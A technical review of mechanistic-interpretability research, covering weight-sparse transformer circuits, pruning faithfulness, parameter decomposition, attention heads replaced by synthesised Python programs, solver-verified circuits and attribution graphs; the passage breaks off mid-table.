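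Keeping almost all weights at zero is meant to discourage superposition. To read a feature stored across 700 dimensions, a neuron needs 700 nonzero weights. When few nonzero weights are allowed, training should favour storing each feature in one or a few dimensions, also called channels.

After every training step, the software sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The model starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed falls over roughly the first half of training. With fewer nonzero weights, circuits became smaller but predictions got worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better.

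### Pruning to the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to close a list with either one bracket or two.

The nodes of their circuits are single neurons and channels, and the edges are the nonzero weights between them. This is much finer than a circuit made of whole heads and MLPs. To find a circuit, they give every node a switch that, when off, fixes the node at its average value over the training data. An optimiser then adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes, producing the smallest circuit it can find with a loss of 0.15. That loss means a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct token. The switches have the same settings for every prompt and position, so a single circuit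 has to handle the whole task.

When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. They also found that ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task.

### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the model's vocabulary, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form one token, so a string begins with either `("` or `('`. The circuit works as follows:

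1. The token's embedding activates one channel for `("` and another for `('`.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these channels. One is positive for both tokens, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it records the type.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector to decide where to attend and copies the type from there to the last token.
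4. A positive value raises the score of `")` and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

With idealised values, the text `print('hello` gives:

| | `print` | `('` | `hello` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Type | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The last token attends mainly to the second position and receives a negative number, so the model closes the string with a single quotation mark. In code, the algorithm is roughly:

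```
is_quote   = 1 if token in [(", ('] else 0
quote_type = +1 if token is (", -1 if token is (', else 0
recalled   = average of quote_type so far, weighted towards is_quote
answer     = ") if recalled > 0 else ')
```

The third line is a "select" and an "aggregate" in RASP. These lines don't specify what happens when the text contains earlier strings of both types, and Gao and colleagues are confident of the mechanism only for examples from their task. The circuit uses 9 of the two neurons' and attention channels' 41 edges. The other 32 presumably matter on other text.

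A second circuit determines whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. When the code assigns `current = set()`, one head copies the name "current" to the position of `set()`. When the name appears again, a later head finds the position with the matching name and copies the type from it. The copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted also attaches information to one position and searches for it from another.

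### Counting brackets by averaging

In the list task, the model should write `]]` inside a nested list and `]` inside a flat one. The circuit chooses between them using an average instead of a count. One channel is active on every opening bracket. A head in layer 2 attends almost equally to all the tokens so far, so it writes the average of that channel to the stream. A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. This head has a built-in sink, which absorbs attention without passing on information. When the average is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink, but when it is high, the head attends to real tokens and raises the score of `]]`.

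An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Average | Output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 in 10 tokens | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 in 10 tokens | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 in 40 tokens | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 in 20 tokens | 0.20 | `]]` | `]` |

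Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the full, unpruned model. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had analysed. Huang and colleagues' program for nested brackets avoids the problem because it compares the brackets' share with the start marker's share, which shrinks at the same rate.

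A program that counts brackets correctly and one that averages them give the same answers on short lists with no stray brackets, so comparing outputs on those lists would not have revealed the difference. Examining the circuit showed which untested inputs to try.

### Can pruning find a circuit that the model does not use?

Pruning selects nodes that do the task well, but these may not be the nodes the full model relies on. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple English stories and tested how much this matters. The main result, that the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, held up on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

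Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. The model had to predict "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman, instead of the normal "he" and "she". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version. The nonsense circuit was still small enough that a researcher could mistake it for a discovery.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The examples used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced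 circuits that used only the second name, and these failed almost completely when both names had the same gender.

One cause is that the optimiser can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. Another is that pruning shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation scales it back up, which turns a faint signal for the right answer into a strong one. When Drori fixed the normalisation scale at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

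Drori replaced switched-off nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may also have made them less faithful. Using averages probably doesn't remove this problem, since Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass the stricter test of causal scrubbing. Their best evidence is therefore the bracket experiment, because the predicted errors occurred in the full model, where pruning could not have created them.

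### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters, anywhere in the training data. They did not use pruning or tasks.

For each sampled MLP weight, their software sets the weight to zero and records the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. For example, the rule for one weight was "the current token is `import` or `from`". To test a rule, the software restores the weight only where the rule is true, then only where it is false. The rule passes only if the first restoration recovers at least 75 per cent of the lost performance and the second recovers at most 25 per cent. It must also be true at no more than half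 of all positions, because a rule that is always true would otherwise pass.

The final column counts only weights whose rules kept passing, on average and by a clear margin, on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
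| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because those two models share an architecture and training data. The sparse model's rate was less than twice the dense model's on the original text, but more than six times as high on new text. Most of the dense models' apparent successes came from rules that fitted one sample by chance.

About 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no reliable rule. Among weights with a large effect, roughly a quarter had one. Some of the weights without a reliable rule may have a role that the rules couldn't express, since almost all the rules looked only at the current token and its neighbours. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Although the rules are Python code, they specify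 when a weight matters and not what it computes, so joining them would not give a program that does what the network does.

### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while those that could handle scattered weights perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

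The method also requires human work, because the software finds the circuit but people have to turn it into an algorithm. Gao and colleagues did this for three tasks that looked simple, and each took about one researcher-day. That time included removing nodes that pruning had left behind and checking descriptions by changing activations by hand.

In the more complex circuits, a concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other things. The simplified bracket circuit has six channels, with 283 edges to the rest of the model. The 11 attention channels and 48 neurons left out of the simplified version have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think someone who didn't know the task might have found the quotation circuit by following its edges, but that this is unlikely for the bracket circuit.

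The size of an activation can carry information too. Gao and colleagues tried restricting every node in a circuit to two values, which would make it close to Boolean logic. This often worked, but not for every task. The node for nesting depth needs three values, one each for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. The values in some attention channels grow steadily through the text so that recent tokens get more attention, and a program would need a formula for them.

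### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Since nobody is likely to deploy sparse models, Gao and colleagues also tried to use one to study an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP. A bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training penalised translation errors. It also combined the two models by running the early layers of one, converting the activations with a bridge, and running the remaining layers of the other. The output should match the dense model's, whichever model runs first.

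In one experiment with a dense and a sparse model of four layers each, Gao and colleagues found a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark. On text with a double quotation mark, they set that channel to the value it has for a single one and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

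These edits suggest that the dense model stores something corresponding to each channel. They don't show that it processes the information through the same steps, and an extracted program would have to get those steps right. Training also switched between the models only once per run, although a model with L layers allows 2^L combinations. For larger models, Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by building a bridged sparse model for one narrow subject, such as deception.

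### Splitting a dense model's own weights

Parameter decomposition doesn't train a second language model. It splits the weights of an existing one into simple pieces that add up to the original. This also distinguishes it from transcoders, which imitate a layer with a wider network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the third in a series of such methods. The first, APD, treated each piece as a full set of weights for the whole model, which takes too much memory for large networks. The second, SPD, splits each matrix W separately:

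W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector points along v, multiplies u by that amount, and adds the result to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition. Training favors sets of pieces where only a few are needed for any one input.

A piece counts as unneeded only if it can be removed in any combination with other unneeded pieces without changing the result. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both are needed. SPD tests random combinations. The newest method, VPD, also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

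Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position. In further runs, they set the maximum number of pieces to between half and four times that of this run, though the number used hardly changed, which suggests that it reflects the model and not the settings. But with just the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training.

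They then looked for the pieces of the model behind single predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. If pruning switches off everything outside the circuit, six pieces are enough, and the probability rises to 0.895. These six suggest a simple explanation in which one path carries femaleness forward from "princess" and another responds to the verb. But when an adversary chose which of the discarded pieces to switch partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that withstood such attacks much better had 150 pieces. For closing an angle bracket after "< u , v", the two circuits had 14 and 158 pieces.

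The small circuits reproduce the answer but leave out most of what the model does to reach it, including whatever suppresses competing answers. Gao and colleagues used the easier test, which fixes everything outside the circuit at its average, so their quotation circuit might also grow under an adversarial test. But a strong enough adversary can break any explanation by exploiting random noise, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to require. Their decomposition withstands about 20 steps of adversarial search reasonably well but collapses by 160.

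The result is not yet a program either, because the graphs show how strongly one piece influences another but not the function that connects them. Running a graph therefore still requires the original model. Each graph also covers only one prompt. When "prince" replaced "princess" in the prompt, 95 of the 150 pieces stayed in the graph and 65 new ones appeared.

### Factoring a matrix into sparse parts

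*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, by Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), applies the sparsity of Gao and colleagues to an existing model. It approximates each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones, W ≈ AB. This creates a row of intermediate units between A and B. Each unit reads from a limited set of inputs and writes to a limited set of outputs. An algorithm from model compression chooses A and B so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a small sample of real activations.

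Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in several models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small and the largest model, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or a version of VPD. Exact factorisations of the GPT-2 matrix into dense parts also needed more connections than their method, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not from factoring alone.

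They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small. The errors of 48 approximations then added up, so they retrained the nonzero values:

| GPT-2 small, 26.8 million nonzero weights | Tokens of text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factored | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Factored, then retrained | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Trained as a sparse model from the start | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

The factored model matches the sparse one after training on less than 1 per cent as much text. But about a third of its weights are nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, so a typical unit has far more connections to follow. The retraining also minimised errors in predicting text, not differences from the original GPT-2. A circuit in the retrained model may therefore describe a similar model rather than GPT-2 itself, and the circuit scores compare the circuit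 only with the retrained model.

Yan and colleagues did not reduce any of these circuits to a few lines of code. In the circuit for completing a span of years, where the second year must be later than the first, they examined six high-ranking units out of 9,208. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. These labels don't explain how the model compares the two years.

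## Attention heads in language models replaced by code

Someone still has to turn the circuits from sparse models into algorithms. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model to do a similar job for one kind of component, the attention head, in ordinary dense networks. The language model is given examples of where a head attends and writes Python functions meant to reproduce the pattern. The best function then replaces the head's own attention calculation while the rest of the network keeps running.

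They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models: 144 each in BERT-base and GPT-2 small, 704 in TinyLlama and 672 in Llama-3B.

### From attention patterns to Python

For a text of n tokens, a head's attention pattern is an n-by-n table. Each row shows how one token divides its attention. In BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

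Hayes and colleagues record these tables on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and summarise them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. The prompt for one head in GPT-2's first layer shows "followed" attending to itself with a weight of 0.998, "smile" attending to itself with 0.993, and so on. A program for that head could be as short as this:

```
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
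    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    return tokens, np.eye(len(tokens))
```

The last line returns a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so every token attends only to itself. Programs can also call standard grammar software, for example to find the subject of a verb.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the library. Software runs each function, compares its table with the real one, and shows Claude the best and worst cases so that it can revise the function once. The whole library took fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150 in model calls, or roughly nine cents per head. Finally, each head is matched with the best program written for any head in the same model.

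This method avoids the rapid growth in the number of paths that stopped the translation into RASP. Each program computes its table directly from the text, so a model with twice as many heads needs at most twice as many programs.

### Measuring the overlap

The score for a program is called intersection over union. It compares the real table A with the program's table B, entry by entry:

overlap = (sum of the smaller entries) / (sum of the larger entries)

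Suppose a head reads "The cat sat" and attends mostly to the first token, while the program always attends only to the first token:

| Row | Real attention | Program | Sum of smaller entries | Sum of larger entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| sat | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The overlap is 2.5/3.5, or 71 per cent. This is stricter than measuring the share of attention that the program put in the right place, which is 2.5 of the 3 units, or 83 per cent. An overlap of 79 per cent means that about 88 per cent of the attention is in the right place.

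Hayes and colleagues report higher averages for larger models. BERT came out worst. An appendix gives lower averages than the main text for two of the models, and also shows how well each head's own program did:

| Model | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for that head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama | 74% | 67% | 28% |
| Llama-3B | 79% | not given | not given |

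The best program for a head was one written for a different head in 95.8 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues conclude that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. But the last column also suggests that Claude usually failed to describe the head it was shown, and that much of the fit came from searching through hundreds of programs afterwards. A small handwritten library of common patterns might have done nearly as well.

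### Running the code inside the model

Hayes and colleagues ran the programs inside the models, replacing the best-fitted heads first, because a high overlap doesn't show that a model still works when programs replace its heads. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice between ten tokens. When they replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity on TinyStories rose by 16 per cent in the best case they report.

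They compared this with two alternatives. Giving heads programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. Deleting heads did less damage, but in GPT-2 and Llama-3B it was still worse than using programs from the right category at every level tested. In TinyLlama, deletion and these programs gave the same results until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced.

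The models also answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Replacing 30 to 40 per cent of the heads with programs did not significantly lower the scores, and Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that programs can almost completely capture what those heads do. This is hard to accept because deleting heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them with programs, up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. If a model does as well without a head as with a program in its place, the benchmark can't show that the program is right. Each score also rests on only 200 questions, so a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

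### Heads that mostly attend to the first token

Many of the best-fitted heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token. Attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant to a head, the weight has to go somewhere. It often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink.

A program for such a head can score well and still miss what the head does. Suppose a head gives 90 per cent of its attention to the first token and 10 per cent to the subject of the sentence. A program that always attends to the first token has an overlap of 0.9/1.1, or 82 per cent. But the head's output is an attention-weighted average of vectors, called values, from the positions it attends to. If the first token's value is close to zero, almost all of the head's output comes from the 10 per cent that the program leaves out.

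First-token values are often close to zero, according to Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. Across the 14 models they studied, an average of more than 12 per cent of heads could be switched off without changing the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by more than one percentage point. The inactive heads varied with the input. The size of a head's output identified them better than its attention to the first token, which would have missed heads amounting to more than 7 per cent of the total. An overlap score that ignores the values can miss inactive heads in the same way.

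*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) removed heads one at a time from three newer models and found that the heads that attended most to the first token made almost no difference to MMLU scores. It also removed a quarter of the heads of Llama-3.1-8B in order of first-token attention, highest first. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 67.3 to 63.1 per cent, but perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Multiple-choice scores can therefore stay fairly steady while the model's predictions get much worse, so the perplexity results of Hayes and colleagues are the more informative ones.

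In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs works better than deleting them, which suggests that the programs carry some useful information. Part of this advantage may have a simpler cause, since a program that attends to the first token gives later layers something close to the output they normally receive, while deletion gives them zero. A stricter baseline would make every replaced head attend only to the first token.

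### The parts that stay neural

The code supplies only the attention weights. The trained network still computes the values and projects their weighted average back into the residual stream. The MLPs, which hold most of the parameters in a typical transformer, are unchanged. Even if every head had a perfect program, the code would show only where each head attends, and the rest of the model would still be a neural network.

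The program also computes its answer differently. A real head compares vectors in the residual stream that earlier layers have already processed. If a head in layer 10 attends to the subject of the sentence, earlier layers have somehow identified which word is the subject. The program gets this from grammar software, so it describes where the head attends but not how the model identifies the subject. If someone edited an earlier layer so that the model treated another word as the subject, the program's output would not change.

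Rules taken from the weights can reveal behavior that is easy to miss in examples of strong attention. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) broke the inputs and outputs of GPT-2 small's heads into features and calculated which pairs of input features promote or suppress each output feature. One output feature is active when "://" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "com", as in a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away and suppresses the feature. Someone who looked only at cases where the feature was active would miss this exception.

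More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had such exceptions. About 100 simple rules were enough to describe most features, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was also easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it.

### A circuit checked by a solver

Hayes and colleagues accept approximate programs for many heads, but Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, requires exact agreement on one small task, choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. He checks the result with a solver, software that either finds an input that violates a claim or proves that none exists.

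Solvers work best with sums, comparisons and multiplication by fixed numbers. GPT-2's attention, activation function and layer normalisation all use other operations. Somani therefore trained a model the size of GPT-2 with simpler attention and a simpler activation function, then removed layer normalisation through further training, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. The simpler attention still multiplies pairs of variables, because it compares vectors from two positions. In the heads he selected, he replaced that comparison with a fixed rule about tokens and positions.

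He first tried to find exact circuits that the model already had, for quotation marks and for a similar choice between square and curly brackets. In each round he chose a circuit using one set of prompts and tested it on new ones:

| Prompts used to choose the circuit | New prompts | Quotation marks: correct | Brackets: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
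| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The last bracket circuit was perfect, but it contained all 144 of the model's heads. Both tasks require finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so a harder algorithm can't explain why the bracket task needed so many more heads. The model had spread the bracket computation across more heads.

Somani then built an exact circuit instead of continuing to look for one. He fixed a list of 1,280 prompts, wrote rules for two heads, and retrained the whole model with the rules in place. The retrained model chose correctly on every prompt. But when he removed both rules, none of its choices changed, so the inserted code was not needed for the answers it was supposed to explain.

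The cause was partly in the original model. Before any rules were inserted, deleting the same two heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct, because other components could make the choice without them. Retraining had extended this to the remaining 24 prompts.

In the final version, Somani froze everything except the weights that read from and write to the programmed heads, so training could no longer create another route around them. The model was again right on all 1,280 prompts, and on 1,256 without the programmed heads. So in the full model the code determines the answer for 24 prompts, and the backup route can handle the rest.

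### What the solver proved

The proof covers only part of the model, a circuit with three connections that runs from the token embeddings through the first MLP and one programmed head to the output, with everything else switched off. One of the two rules had turned out to be unnecessary.

Somani verified four properties of this circuit. It gives the same answer as a reference program on all 1,280 prompts, and its answer doesn't change when irrelevant parts of the text do. Each of the three connections is necessary, since removing any one changes the answer on 640 prompts. Small changes to the final residual stream also leave the answer unchanged.

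Running the circuit on the listed prompts would be enough to check its choices, but the last property covers infinitely many cases. If every coordinate of the residual stream can shift by up to ε, the correct quotation mark's lead over the other mark can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' output weights. For example, if the lead is 3 points and that sum is 200, the choice is safe for any ε below 3/200, or 0.015. The smallest such limit in the real circuit was 0.01515. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

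These proofs don't apply to longer or different prompts, and the circuit fails on an input the solver found outside the list. The proofs also don't show that the original model closes strings this way. Somani states both limits. The first MLP also remains neural, but the solver can handle it because it consists of simple pieces.

In another experiment, Somani applied the solver to a quotation circuit from the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues. Automatic synthesis had found a program that matched the circuit on every example in the dataset. The solver then found that the program and the circuit disagreed on a three-token input consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The solver had compared the program with a small network trained to imitate the circuit, but the circuit itself gave the same answer as the imitation on this input.

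### Circuits with guarantees over a range of inputs

A list of prompts suits text, but images vary continuously, so Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that stay close to the full network's output for every image within a small distance of a given one. They connect the circuit and the full network to the same input and treat the pair as one large network. A standard verification tool checks whether their outputs can differ by more than a chosen amount. The search removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the guarantee still holds.

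They compared these circuits with ones chosen by the usual method, which tests only sample images:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held over the whole range | Average size, sampled and proved | Average time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 s and 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 s and 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 s and 17 min |
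| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 3 min |

All the proved circuits held for slightly altered images, and on average they needed only one to three more components than the sampled circuits. Most of the sampled circuits were therefore nearly right, missing only a few components that mattered for those images. The obstacle is verification time. All these networks are small, and verification tools can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. A proved circuit also still consists of the network's own filters and neurons rather than code.

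Removing one component at a time may not find the smallest circuit, because two components can cancel each other out, as the pieces in parameter decomposition can. The search then keeps both, even though removing them together would be harmless. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the guarantee also covers every value the removed components could take, provided those values can occur in any combination.

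*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee, that the components in a circuit would stay there if a few of the examples used to find it changed. It runs a circuit-finding method many times on random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components that the method selects consistently. For example, if each subset omits about nine examples in ten and a component appears in more than 90 per cent of the runs, the paper's formula guarantees with high confidence that the component would stay in the circuit after any four changes to the list of examples. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections with equal or better accuracy. The guarantee doesn't show that a circuit agrees with the model on new inputs.

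### Simplified heads on unfamiliar inputs

Replacing part of a network with something simpler can work well on familiar inputs and fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, the second layer must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers compressed the vectors that control this layer's attention, keeping only the directions in which the vectors varied most.

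With four dimensions, the compressed model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the compressed model often disagreed with it. Compression preserved coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that were rarely needed for the familiar arrangements.

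A second simplification, sending all the attention to the highest-scoring token, had the opposite effect. It made almost no difference up to the trained depth, but on deeper strings the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original. Using it to predict the original's mistakes on those strings would therefore give too low a count.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java functions. One head helped the model repeat names that had appeared earlier. When they compressed only that head, agreement with the original model on repeated names fell to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in programming languages the model had not been trained on. They simplified one head at a time and suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects.

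Hayes and colleagues' programs face the same risk, since the patterns, the overlap scores and the perplexity results all come from TinyStories. The question-answering benchmarks use other kinds of text, but on those benchmarks deleting heads often worked just as well as replacing them with programs.

### How errors add up

Llama-3B has 672 heads. Suppose each had a program that was right on 99 per cent of inputs, and that the programs' errors were independent. The probability that all of them were right on a given input would be

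0.99⁶⁷² ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1 per cent.

On average, between six and seven heads would be wrong on each input. For all the heads to be right on 90 per cent of inputs, each program would need to be right about 99.98 per cent of the time. The actual programs fall well short of that, with an average overlap of 79 per cent.

However, the assumption of independence may be badly wrong, because programs could fail on the same inputs, such as sentences with unusual grammar. If all 672 programs failed on the same 1 per cent of inputs, they would all be right on the other 99 per cent. If their failures were spread as evenly as possible, at least one program would be wrong on every input. From the accuracy of each program alone, we can therefore conclude only that all 672 are right together on between 0 and 99 per cent of inputs.

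An incorrect replacement for a head may also do no harm. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several language models and found that later components often made up for part of the loss. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the other components have restored 0.3. Perhaps 30 per cent of this repair comes from layer normalisation, which scales up what remains when a head's contribution disappears. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

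Models can also tolerate damaged inputs. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers on clean number sequences and found that the models often continued a sequence correctly after some of its numbers had been replaced or deleted. Even removing all eight heads in one layer barely reduced this ability on average.

Errors can also make one another worse. Tan and colleagues show that the effect of changing one pathway into a component can depend on what happens to another, so two changes that are harmless separately may do damage together. An error in one head may also give later layers activations unlike any they received in training. Hayes and colleagues' programs are partly protected because they read the original text, so an early error can't change where a replaced head attends. It can still change the values that the head passes on and the attention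 of every head that remains neural.

Researchers have to run all the replacements together to see how these effects balance out, and the result applies only to the inputs tested. A guarantee would have to allow for the worst combination of errors, and doing so weakened the compact proofs for finding a maximum. Researchers can match the original model exactly on a single input by adding back whatever the readable parts miss, as attribution graphs do with their error terms, but that remainder is unexplained.

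## Attribution graphs in production language models

Hayes and colleagues replaced attention patterns with code and left the MLPs neural, whereas attribution graphs keep the model's own attention patterns and replace the MLPs with more readable features. Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one token after one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges show how strongly each feature raised or lowered another.

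### Replacing the MLPs with a transcoder

Superposition makes single neurons hard to read, so a transcoder imitates an MLP with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used transcoders to trace circuits. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, for example:

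a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations of the features in the first three layers, and ŷ₃ is the transcoder's estimate of the third MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make the estimates accurate and penalises active features to keep their number low.

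| Largest transcoder for each model | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised error in imitating the MLPs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because each feature can write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed Copenhagen features only in the first layer. But the shorter graph can omit real steps. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, and if the model does this too, the cross-layer graph misses it.

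Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy prompts, where the original was more than 80 per cent confident. Code that reproduced the replacement model perfectly would still disagree with the original on half of the test prompts.

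### An exact copy for a single prompt

Small errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues make a corrected copy, called the local replacement model, for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and layer-normalisation divisors, and hold these fixed in the copy. At every layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's. With these changes, the copy gives exactly the original's output, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

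Once attention and normalisation are fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. Each earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a weight, which combines all the routes between the two through the residual stream and the attention heads. With invented numbers, the input to a feature that favours the answer "Austin" might be:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
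| "Texas" feature | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
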